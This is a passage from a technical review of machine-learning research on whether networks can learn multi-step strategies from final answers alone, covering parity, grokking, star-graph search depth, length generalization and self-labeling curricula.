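They could request labels for any strings they chose, which usually isn't possible. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) instead compares two orders of training on a single mixture of sparse and ordinary strings. The curriculum uses the sparse strings first, and they can be identified by counting the ones in each string, without knowing the hidden subset. Abbe and colleagues proved that if sparse strings are rare enough and the subset has at least six positions, a two-layer network trained with the curriculum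 learns in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. Without the curriculum, no fully connected network of similar size can learn in fewer than about d² steps, however many layers it has. The lower bound assumes some random noise in each update, because nobody knows how to prove such bounds for plain SGD. The upper bound assumes training one layer at a time.

Their experiments showed the same pattern without these assumptions. They trained all layers of a larger network together on 100-bit strings. About 1% of the strings were sparse, with a single 1 on average. With the curriculum, 100,000 strings were enough for every subset size they tried, whereas in random order larger subsets made the task harder. But when half of the strings were sparse, random order already worked well, and the curriculum made training take longer.

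Unlike the reinforcement learning experiments with partial solutions and worked examples, which supplied correct steps, a parity curriculum uses only problems and final answers. The network, the labeling rule and, in the work by Abbe and colleagues, even the pool of examples stay the same. But the answer to an easy enough problem amounts to a piece of the strategy, so a curriculum and step supervision overlap more than they seem to.

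### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Ordinary networks can learn parity from labels alone when the hidden subset is small. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tried 15 network configurations on strings of up to 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. They used fresh random strings at every step, so the networks couldn't memorize anything. In every case, with a suitable learning rate, SGD found the subset within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. In most configurations, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly.

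Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that SGD does not find the answer by wandering at random. A random search sometimes succeeds early, and it is more likely to find the answer on its first try than on any later one. In a million runs, none succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's random starting weights and hardly at all on which strings it then saw. Making the network wider brought diminishing returns, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of guesses it makes in parallel.

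Alternatively, the network may make steady progress that its loss doesn't reveal. The gradient contains a very small amount of information about the subset. Barak and colleagues showed where this information comes from by working out the gradient for a single artificial neuron whose weights all start at 1. The gradient for each weight is a correlation between the neuron's on-off state and a parity, which involves k − 1 positions if the weight belongs to a hidden position and k + 1 otherwise. The neuron is on when at least half of the bits are +1, and this majority rule correlates slightly more with parities of fewer positions. The weights at the hidden positions therefore get slightly larger gradients from the first step.

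A *progress measure* is a quantity, calculated from a network's weights during training, that changes steadily and predicts success while the loss is flat. Barak and colleagues used the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose throughout the flat stretch, and it behaved differently when they trained the network on random labels, where there was nothing to learn.

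A second simplified network explains why the loss then drops so suddenly. It multiplies k sums together, each covering a separate group of positions that contains one hidden position. On average, the weight at each hidden position grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 such weights. If they all start at the same value w₀ and there are three of them, then

dw/dt = w², so w(t) = w₀ / (1 − w₀t)

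In this formula, the weight goes to infinity at time 1/w₀ but has only doubled by half that time. With six hidden positions, the growth rate is w⁵, and the weight has grown by only 19% at the halfway point. The accuracy stays near 50% until the weights at the hidden positions exceed all the others combined, which happens only at the very end. Barak and colleagues proved that, for three or more hidden positions, this network's error rate is at least 49% for nearly all the training time it needs to reach zero errors.

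This is credit assignment in its simplest form. Each weight gets a useful signal only to the extent that the other weights are already correct, and at the start none of them are. Reinforcement learning on language models also produces long flat stretches and sudden rises, but there the model has to sample a success before it can learn from it.

A flat loss is therefore poor evidence that a network is learning nothing. It is also poor evidence that a breakthrough is coming, because the loss looks the same whether the network needs another thousand steps or another trillion. Barak and colleagues found that the time to success on larger problems grew faster than the trend on smaller ones. The transformer that failed on 32 bits may well have been making progress that didn't show in the loss, but far too slowly to matter.

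### Grokking, a delay after the training data is fitted

Wies and colleagues called the jumps in their experiment grokking, but the term comes from work on a different kind of flat stretch. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The researchers represented each number as a separate symbol, so the network had no information about the number's size or digits.

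The network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In another task, where the network trained on between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose at nearly the same time.

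Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a small transformer had learned when it grokked modular addition. It places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. Modulo 113, for example, adding 20 to 100 means rotating by 100/113 of a full turn and then by another 20/113. The result is a full turn plus 7/113, so the answer is 7. The network represents these rotations as sines and cosines at several frequencies, meaning that some of its circles go around more than once as the numbers run from 0 to 112. It then combines them with the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. For each frequency ω, an answer c gets a score proportional to

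cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b)) cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b)) sin(ωc)

The score is highest when c equals a + b modulo 113, and adding up several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out from its neighbors. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that transformers handle modular multiplication in much the same way, by using logarithms to turn it into addition.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could build progress measures that tracked it through three phases of training. The network first memorized the training entries, then gradually built the rotation circuit while still relying on the memorized answers, and finally removed those answers. Accuracy on unseen entries rose suddenly during this last phase, which they call cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorized answers as noise that hid a general method already largely in place.

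In both tasks, progress measures revealed steady change underlying a sudden jump in performance. The measure for modular addition required reverse-engineering the trained network first, which limits its use as a warning of the jump. Weight movement in parity can be tracked without that analysis, but it doesn't show what the network is about to learn.

### Why generalization comes late

Most explanations of grokking involve the size of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed that networks can fit their training data with large weights but generalize only within a narrower range of weight sizes. A network that starts with large weights quickly memorizes its training data, then drifts slowly toward a solution that generalizes. By controlling the size of the weights, they produced grokking on images and text, where it doesn't normally occur, and eliminated it on arithmetic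 tables.

The drift usually comes from *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves that, in the limit of very small steps and very weak decay, training after memorization amounts to searching for the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly. This search is slow because the training error no longer moves the weights, which leaves only the weak pull of weight decay.

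Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues produced their most dramatic delay without it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows how a delay can arise without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve on paper. The model's inputs contain one weak feature that determines the label exactly and hundreds of random features that happen to match many of the training labels. The weights on the random features adjust quickly, while the weight on the useful feature grows slowly because its signal is weak. The model therefore fits the training data early and generalizes late. Too much weight decay prevents it from generalizing at all.

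Researchers still disagree about which internal change matters most. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that the best sign that a network is about to generalize is that its internal representations concentrate in fewer directions. This held in 30 runs that controlled for the size of the weights. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) cites earlier findings that penalties favoring sparse or low-rank weights also produce delayed generalization, so a preference for small weights isn't the only possible cause.

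None of these explanations depends on credit assignment across several steps. Gning and Dohmatob leave out the search for a hidden subset and give their model the useful feature from the start. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which has no intermediate steps to credit.

Grokking is weaker evidence than parity for the claim that answers alone are a poor guide to a strategy. In parity with fresh strings, the training loss itself stays flat because training can't find weights that reduce it. In the modular arithmetic experiments, training finds such weights almost immediately, but they encode a memorized table. The delay occurs because two solutions fit the same data and training reaches the memorized one first. If anything, final-answer supervision succeeded in modular addition, since the network learned an elegant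 method that nobody had shown it.

The same task can produce both patterns. When Barak and colleagues trained networks on a small fixed set of parity strings, the networks memorized the set first and found the hidden positions much later. Some of the plateaus that Wies and colleagues observed may also partly follow this pattern. There are only 65,536 strings of 16 bits, so their network trained on each string in its training set more than a hundred times on average before it learned the task.

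Accuracy on the training problems usually shows whether a flat curve follows the parity pattern or the grokking pattern. Bai and colleagues trained a multiplication network on answers alone, and it never fitted its training problems, so its failure follows the parity pattern.

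## Tracing a path through a graph without writing down the steps

Longer parity and multiplication problems involve more steps, but also more possibilities or terms to handle at once. A larger hidden subset must be found among more candidates, and longer factors have more partial products in each column. In a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges), by contrast, researchers can lengthen the route to be found without adding choices along the way. They can then measure how many dependent steps a network learns to take when trained on final answers alone. Published results range from zero to 20 steps.

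### A star with three branches

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the test that most of this work uses. In a star graph, several branches of equal length lead out from a start node. The network sees the edges in random order, followed by the start node and a target node at the end of one branch. It has to find the way from the start to the target. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three branches:

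```
              8 --- 2 --- 7    target
            /
start    4 --- 9 --- 1 --- 3
            \
              5 --- 10 --- 6
```

The list of edges might be 5–10, 2–7, 4–9, 10–6, 8–2, 4–5, 1–3, 4–8, 9–1. The first node on the path from 4 to 7 is 8. The easiest way to find it is to work backward from 7, which occurs in only one edge, 2–7. The other edge containing 2 is 8–2, and the other edge containing 8 is 4–8, which reaches the start. The graph is three steps deep, counting edges from start to target, but two lookups are enough to find 8.

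The node numbers are random labels, so they give no clue to the route. Nodes 8, 9 and 5 each share one edge with the start and one with a node farther out, so nothing near the start singles out 8. On graphs without such equal branches, *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports that models answering directly relied heavily on how many edges led into each candidate answer. In a star graph, a network that hasn't traced the route can only guess among the start's neighbors, and with three branches it is right a third of the time.

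As in parity, partial progress doesn't help. A network that traces back from 7 to 2 and stops there still has to guess among 8, 9 and 5. Searching outward from 4 as well helps only once the two searches meet. Outcome reward would also have trouble teaching the tracing, though for a different reason than on the six-step task. Guesses would succeed often enough to provide a gradient, but rewarding a lucky guess wouldn't reinforce any part of the tracing.

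Graphs two steps deep are an exception because the answer is the node that shares an edge with the target, so a single lookup finds it.

### Why showing the whole path did not help

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their networks to output the whole path, 4 8 2 7, rather than only its first node. The training text contains every node on the route, but it provides less step supervision than it appears to. In ordinary language-model training, the network receives the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one, a method called *teacher forcing*. Once it has received 8, it can find 2 by looking up the edge that leads outward from 8, without using the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. It works for every node except the first, which is the only one that requires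 tracing.

They trained a small transformer, the 36-layer language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network of a different design, using 200,000 graphs of one shape at a time. The networks fitted their training data on all but the widest graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about 50% of the time with two branches, 20% with five and 10% with ten, the same as guessing. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the networks followed its branch to the end more than 95% of the time, whether or not the target was there.

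Training GPT-2 Large on the first node alone also left it at chance, so the first node is hard to learn even without the cheat. The cheat lets the network predict the rest of the path without learning the tracing, which those later nodes could otherwise have helped it learn.

Two changes to the training restored that help. In the first, the networks wrote the path backward from the target, so they could find each node with one lookup. All three networks then got at least 96% of paths right on every graph shape except the one with 20 branches, where only GPT-2 Large succeeded. The second change replaced the path in the input with identical placeholders, so the network had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then got at least 97% of paths right on four-step graphs with five and ten branches, where teacher forcing had left it at chance. It also got 99% right on two-branch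 graphs nine steps deep.

The second change is good evidence about capacity. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, the network had to work out the whole route internally before producing the first node. The model, the training targets and the number of graphs were the same as in the failed runs, and the only difference was that the network could no longer see the earlier nodes of the path. However, the small transformer succeeded only on the easiest graph shape, and Mamba did not succeed on any.

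Later papers add other training targets that require the network to look ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state and reports close to 100% on every star graph it tested. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model trained with a target based on the order of upcoming tokens solved a five-branch graph, while plain training and training to predict several tokens at once both failed. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds that when predicting several tokens does work, the network traces the path backward from the goal node.

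Bachmann and Nagarajan also give a theoretical reason why the first node is so hard to learn by itself. Suppose the network has to combine l operations, each from a set C of candidates, and a single wrong operation makes the answer arbitrary. A learner that sees only the first node then has to search

|C|ˡ combinations

Ten candidates for each of four operations make 10,000 combinations. But a star graph repeats the same lookup at every step, and they acknowledge that a learner inclined to reuse one operation would have only ten candidates to try. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so nothing in its design makes it reuse an operation. The argument explains why failure is likely on this task, but it doesn't prove that failure must happen. They also expected very short routes to be learnable, but the shortest they tested were four steps long.

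Later experiments have reproduced the failure at four steps. Frydenlund used two million graphs, reshuffled their edges on every pass and trained each version of the task 11 times from different starting weights. No run succeeded with two to five branches, and training on the first node alone didn't help. In 2025, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* again found chance-level accuracy.

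The layout matters here, as it did for multiplication. When Frydenlund kept each branch's edges together and in order and put the question before the graph, every run succeeded. Moving only the question did not help. Keeping the branches in order but leaving the question at the end worked every time with two branches and only one time in 11 with five. Ordering a branch leaves the network less tracing to do, because the next edge on the route is always the next one in the list.

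### Training on many depths at once

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got a very small transformer to search much deeper. It had six layers with one attention head each, and it had to name the next node on the way to a goal. The graphs had up to 41 nodes, with extra edges to make shortcuts useless, and their depths were spread evenly up to 20. After training on 883 million graphs, the network was nearly perfect on new graphs at every depth. (At 20 steps, 41 nodes leave room for only two full branches.)

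Saparov and colleagues worked out how the network does this. For each node, the network stores a set of other nodes that can be reached from it. Each layer extends this set by merging it with the set of one of its farthest nodes. If the set for node 4 contains node 2, and the set for node 2 contains a node two steps farther on, the next layer can add that node to the set for node 4. The distance covered can double with every layer, so six layers are more than enough for 20 steps.

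Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved a capacity result of this kind. A transformer with k layers, where k is at least three, can look ahead

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps

For eight layers, that is 33. Their construction lets every position attend to every other, as does the network of Saparov and colleagues, whereas in most language models a position cannot attend to later ones. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist. The paper separately proves that training finds a search strategy when a two-layer network learns from written search steps.

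Training on graphs of mixed depths gives the network partial credit that a single depth does not, as the easy strings did for parity. A network that can do one lookup solves the shallowest graphs, and each further step it learns lets it solve another share of the training problems.

Easy graphs are not enough, however. Saparov and colleagues trained the same network on the same number of random graphs in which most routes were only one or two steps long. Its accuracy was low even at five steps, a length that was present but rare in its training data. A network trained evenly on depths of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

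Even with the balanced mixture, the share of 14 training runs in which an eight-layer network learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, making the network bigger did not reliably reduce the training it needed. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, although they tested only small networks.

### Training on one depth at a time

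In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) argue that these results are compatible if we distinguish executing a strategy from discovering it. Results from training on mixed depths show that transformers can trace long routes internally once they have the right weights, but not whether training finds those weights when every problem is equally deep. To test this, they trained each model on star graphs with a fixed depth and a fixed number of branches, using only the first node as the target. They started at three steps and went one step deeper each time a model succeeded. They were partly interested in whether models have to write out their reasoning, which a later section discusses.

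A model passed a depth if it did better than guessing with at least one of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10). The significance level was strict, at 1 in 100,000, but the required accuracy was low. With ten branches and 100 test problems, 26 correct answers were enough, whereas guessing gets 10 on average. The low threshold hardly affects the results for fine-tuned models (existing models trained further on the task), because they nearly always scored close to perfect or at chance. It matters more for models that only received a prompt, such as GPT-5.4, which passed a depth of six steps with about 42% accuracy on ten-branch graphs.

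The table shows the deepest level at which each model beat chance, before and after training. The prompted models saw three solved problems and had to answer directly. The small transformer has eight layers and 1.6 million parameters. The Qwen models are open-weight models from Alibaba, and the GPT models are from OpenAI.

| Model | Training graphs per run | Deepest level with examples in the prompt | Deepest level after training |
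|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | not applicable | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | not tested | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 7 | fine-tuning not available |

The small transformer solved three-step graphs with two to five branches and failed at four steps. Xu and colleagues present this result as contradicting Bachmann and Nagarajan, but the earlier tests began at four steps, so the two papers agree about small networks trained on one depth.

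Making the network larger did not raise this limit. Xu and colleagues tried up to 32 layers, eight attention heads and four times the width, one change at a time, and every version performed at chance on four-step graphs. Some of the larger versions also failed on three-step graphs that the original had solved.

The network first learned to name any neighbor of the start, which brought its accuracy up to chance. In successful runs, accuracy on new graphs then jumped to nearly 100%. In failed runs, accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance while the error on the training graphs kept falling, because the network was memorizing them.

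In these failures, the network memorizes because it can't find the strategy, and memorizing then removes most of the remaining gradient. This doesn't quite match the parity pattern, where training can't reduce the error at all, or the grokking pattern, where generalization eventually follows memorization. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their smaller networks for up to 500 passes through the data to allow for grokking, but it never occurred.

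When the small transformer did succeed on graphs with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the target's branch, moving from the target in early layers toward the start in later ones. When it failed, its attention spread almost evenly over all branches. This suggests that it learned to trace backward from the target, though attention patterns alone can't prove it.

### Whether more training would raise the ceiling

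The language models had far more parameters than the small transformer, yet training took them only one or two steps deeper, and Qwen 2.5-7B no deeper at all. Xu and colleagues conclude that scale does little for discovery. In the table, for models tested both from a prompt and after training, training added at most one step to the depth at which they already beat chance. This suggests a more specific explanation, that larger models may reach deeper mainly because they start closer to the strategy.

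GPT-4o learned to solve five-step graphs from only 100 training examples, over ten passes. With two branches, 100 answers give at most 100 bits about which branch is right. That is very little for learning a search procedure from nothing, so GPT-4o had probably learned most of the procedure in pretraining. Even before this training, it got about 80% of two-branch, four-step problems right with three examples in the prompt.

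GPT-4o's failure at six steps is also hard to interpret, because the model was trained on only 100 examples. Xu and colleagues chose that number because of cost and OpenAI's recommendations, and they acknowledge that more data might let the model handle more steps. The Qwen models were trained on more examples but went through them only once. Judging by the reported batch sizes, that amounts to roughly 250 to 310 weight updates, compared with almost 50,000 for the small transformer.

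Xu and colleagues think data alone is unlikely to remove the limit, partly because the models went so abruptly from perfect accuracy to guessing. But accuracy on parity drops just as abruptly when only the required training time changes. If each additional step in a graph multiplies the training time required, as each additional bit did for parity, models trained for any fixed time will fail abruptly beyond some number of steps, and longer training will raise that number a little.

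Chance may also have affected where the ceiling appeared. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B learned graphs with four and five branches but not with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned every branch count except four. Task difficulty can't explain both patterns, since there is no reason for four branches to be easier than two for one model and harder than ten for the other. More likely, training at this depth succeeds only some of the time. The paper reports a single result for each combination, and other runs might have succeeded at six steps or failed at five.

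The evidence still supports a real limit under these training conditions. GPT-4o and Qwen 3-32B each succeeded with several branch counts at five steps, but both failed with all five branch counts at six steps. The small transformer's limit is better established, because Frydenlund found the same failure using repeated runs and 20 times as many graphs.

The figure of seven steps for GPT-5.4 shows what the model can execute, but it is weak evidence of what the model could learn from final answers. Xu and colleagues could not train it on this task, and they turned off its hidden reasoning so that it had to answer directly. They treat seven as a lower bound on what it could discover, because fine-tuning had done at least as well as prompting for the other models. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-5.4 acquired this ability, and its training may have included similar problems with written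 solutions.

The comparison with Saparov and colleagues also doesn't isolate the effect of mixing depths. Their network was trained on 883 million graphs of mixed depth, while the small transformer was trained on the same 100,000 graphs of one depth up to 500 times. The two networks also differed in design, including which positions could exchange information. In their own experiments, Saparov and colleagues held the network and the number of examples fixed and found that the mix of depths made a large difference, so the mixture very probably matters. A direct test would train one network on equal amounts of single-depth and mixed-depth data, and none of these papers reports one.

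### Where the network might be too small

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write the route backward from the target before answering. All four Qwen models then learned graphs up to 20 steps deep, the deepest tried, in about 20 updates. Even the small transformer reached 20 steps with every branch count except ten.

As with parity, writing the steps also gives the model several passes over the problem instead of one. The result shows that the task is easy to teach, but not that the networks could have traced 20 steps internally, so we can't tell from it whether capacity limited the original runs.

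Implicit chain of thought, which gradually removes the written steps during training, is a better test. With it, the same small transformer learned to answer directly on two-branch graphs up to six steps deep, twice the depth it had reached from answers alone, so its size was not the obstacle for those graphs at least. With three or more branches, the method still failed at four steps. Xu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, but researchers drew the same conclusion about GPT-2 Small and multiplication before a better training method overturned it. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that step supervision during training enabled models to reach depths at least five times greater on this task.

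The best evidence for a capacity limit comes from graphs with many branches. On three-step graphs with ten branches, the small transformer got only about 6% right, less than it would have got by naming a random neighbor of the start node. It never completed the first stage of learning, so it could not reliably identify the start node's neighbors. Pretrained models did not have this problem, and Qwen 2.5-7B solved these graphs perfectly. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the limit on depth to discovery and the limit on breadth to capacity.

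That distinction is plausible, but their other results weaken it. Making the small transformer deeper or wider did not help with ten branches either. The original network solved ten-branch graphs three, five and six steps deep when it was trained on written steps. So it can look up edges in a list that long, even though it never learned to find the start's neighbors from training on answers. Some of the breadth limit may also come from training, and pretrained models may avoid it because they can already look things up in a list.

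### Running deeper than training could reach

Xu and colleagues tested each language model on graphs three to ten steps deep, using the version that had learned the hardest graphs and giving it no further training. The models were nearly perfect at their training depth and below, so they had not simply learned to go back a fixed number of edges, which would fail on shorter routes. All except Qwen 2.5-7B also beat chance on deeper graphs, though accuracy fell with each additional step. Qwen 3-32B, trained on five steps, stayed above chance up to eight, but the same model trained directly on six steps did no better than chance.

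The paper is inconsistent about the maximum number of steps. Its abstract gives eight, but its results section says that GPT-4o went four steps beyond its training depth. That depth was five, according to the paper's rule for choosing which version to test and its table of results, which would make the maximum nine. The paper also says that models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing, yet its tables report direct training only up to six. Neither inconsistency affects the result for Qwen 3-32B.

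This result rules out the explanation that Qwen 3-32B was too small to do better at six steps than it did after training on six-step graphs. The version trained on five-step graphs has the same design and size, started from the same pretrained weights, and beats chance at six steps. Weights that beat chance at six steps therefore exist, and fine-tuning on final answers can reach them, but training on six-step answers did not.

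The five-step model learned the strategy from final answers alone. Whether final answers are enough depends on how hard the training problems are for the model at that stage of training. Training on five steps works like the first stage of a curriculum. The resulting model already solves some six-step graphs by tracing them, so further training on six-step graphs should be able to build on that ability. Mixing depths in training presumably helped Saparov and colleagues' model for the same reason.

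Beating chance on eight-step graphs doesn't show that the model could solve them reliably, and the errors suggest that execution has its own limit. Many wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far from the start, as if a model had traced back from 7 in the example and answered 2. These made up 95% of errors for Qwen 2.5-7B, which had trained on three-step graphs. Models that had failed to learn the strategy made no such errors and instead named neighbors of the start at random.

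A model that follows the right branch but stops partway scores below chance, so accuracy alone would rank it below a model that guesses. The more capable models' errors were less concentrated on the correct branch, and Xu and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned several strategies at once.

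## Running a learned procedure on longer inputs than it was trained on

The star-graph models that learned five-step routes could also trace somewhat longer ones. Length generalization like this can fail for two reasons, and we can't tell them apart from accuracy alone. The network may have learned a rule that works only at the training lengths instead of the strategy, or it may have learned the strategy but be unable to run it for that many steps.

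### Early failures and a rule for predicting them

Anil, Wu and colleagues (*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, 2022) fine-tuned language models with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters to compute the parity of strings of 10 to 21 bits. The parity included every bit, so the models didn't have to find a hidden subset. They were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer strings, and model size made little difference.

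Another version of the task, in which the strings always had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied, suggests why. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones got those right every time but did no better than chance on other counts. It had probably learned to count the ones and give a separate answer for each count, instead of switching between odd and even at every 1, so learning the answer for 20 ones would not help it with 23.

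Training loss didn't predict how well a model would do on longer strings. Models with the same design, the same data and nearly the same loss performed very differently on them, depending on settings such as the learning rate. Fine-tuning models on written steps didn't fix this, because even the early steps went wrong on longer strings. Putting a few worked examples in a large model's prompt helped much more.

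Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a rule for predicting which tasks extend. They defined a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, and it allows a program to compare two positions or move to the next one but not to do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Their conjecture is that a transformer that fits its training data will probably extend to longer inputs under three conditions:

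- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can do it.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

Transformers trained on sorting, counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, or copying a string that has no repeats also worked on inputs longer than any in training. These tasks all have short programs. Addition and parity have no short program in their usual form, and transformers trained on them performed at chance on inputs only five tokens longer than any they had seen.

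Small changes in format bring addition within the rule. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that passes through every column. If the answer starts with the units digit, each new digit depends only on one column and the carry into it. The network also has to find the two digits that belong to the same column, so Zhou and colleagues put matching letters in front of them. With both changes, most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible carries. With the letters but the usual digit order, models handled random sums, where carries are short, but failed on long carries unless the training data contained many of them.

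The conjecture assumes that the network can solve new problems of the training lengths, so it doesn't cover the parity and star-graph experiments where training never achieved this. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also cautions that a task can be hard to learn even if a short program solves it. It argues that a large network with random weights mixes many computations together until training finds one worth improving.

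### Models that label their own harder problems

A network that can handle slightly longer problems than it was trained on can produce its own training data. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a six-layer transformer on two million sums of up to 16 digits, with the units digit first. They then had it answer 50,000 sums of 17 digits and, without checking the answers, trained it on them together with the earlier data. After they repeated this with one more digit each round, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums.

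| Task | Longest problems with correct labels | Longest problems solved after retraining | Filter for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units digit first | 16 digits | 100 digits | none |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 symbols | 120 symbols | none |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | 70 digits | discard short answers |
| Multiplication with written working | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | discard short answers, and require four of five models to agree |
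| Finding a path through a maze | 9 steps | about 30 steps | require three models to agree |

Without a filter, the harder tasks collapsed after a few rounds. Wrong answers at one length made the model worse at the next, where it produced even more of them. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. They use two filters that work without knowing the correct answers. One discards answers much shorter than the longest in the batch, because models that fail on long problems tend to leave something out. The other keeps answers that models trained from different random seeds agree on, because these models often make different mistakes. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit one, single models were right 31% of the time on average, but the answers that at least four out of five models agreed on were right 93% of the time.

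Wrong answers that the researchers inserted on purpose did more harm when they were nearly correct, with a digit missing or off by one, than when they were random numbers. The model tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five. It kept repeating the particular mistakes it had trained on, but often still got new problems right.

In the maze experiments, Lee and colleagues also tried an outside checker. Checking that every move followed an edge of the maze worked much better than checking only that the path ended in the right place. Step supervision has the same advantage over an outcome signal. However, agreement among the models did about as well as the checker in these experiments.

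The maze result is less impressive than the 30-step figure suggests. Every maze had 30 nodes and no loops, so no path could have more than 29 steps, and a path of 25 steps left only four nodes for wrong turns. The mazes with the longest paths were almost a single corridor, so they tested a model's ability to keep writing a long path more than its ability to search.

Self-labeling also needs a procedure that already works on inputs slightly longer than those it was trained on. Multiplication without written working doesn't meet this condition, and Lee and colleagues report that self-labeling is infeasible there. Someone has to supply the longer problems and know which ones are only slightly harder. In addition and copying, the model could handle a larger increase in length after each round, so later rounds could add more length at once. But the researchers chose how much to add using test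 accuracy, which wouldn't normally be available.

### How good a model must be to improve itself

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyze a version of this loop with a reliable checker, which keeps only correct answers for the next round of training. A model with accuracy x that attempts n questions has about nx correct answers to train on. The more it has, the better the guarantee for the next round. Leaving out two small correction terms, the result is

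accuracy after the next round ≥ 1 − k/√x

with high probability, where k is proportional to 1/√n and also depends on the model and on how much the difficulty of the questions varies.

Suppose k is 0.2. For a model that starts at 10%, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 37%, then 67%, then 76%, and levels off at about 77%. For a model that starts at 4%, the guaranteed accuracy is 0. Using four times as many questions halves k, and the guaranteed accuracy then rises from any starting accuracy between about 1% and 89%.

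A weak guarantee doesn't mean training will fail, but the experiments by Liu and colleagues followed the same pattern. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B improved from 39% to 44% over three rounds, while Llama-3.2-1B started at 3% and ended slightly lower. On an easier set, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 19% to 36%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 98% to 97%. Self-improvement therefore has a dead zone much like that of outcome reward, since both need some initial successes.

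Moving from easy to hard problems worked better than using the same mixture throughout on some tasks, but not on others. In experiments with Qwen3-8B, a mostly staged order raised the score by 17 percentage points on long chains of addition and subtraction, while a fully staged order lowered it by almost 7 points on finding the nearest whole number to a root. The theory supports moderate jumps in difficulty, because after a very large jump the model gets too few answers right at the next level.

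### Two ways to sort, equally good at the training length

A network that performs perfectly at its training length may not have learned the general strategy. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, show this for sorting, one of the tasks with a short RASP-L program. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers, without giving them any information about position. Runs of the same setup differed only in their random starting weights. All the networks learned the task perfectly.

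The researchers then disabled attention in the second layer. Some networks still sorted every list correctly, others got almost none right, and hardly any fell in between. The networks that needed both layers could also sort much longer lists almost perfectly, but those that needed only the first could not.

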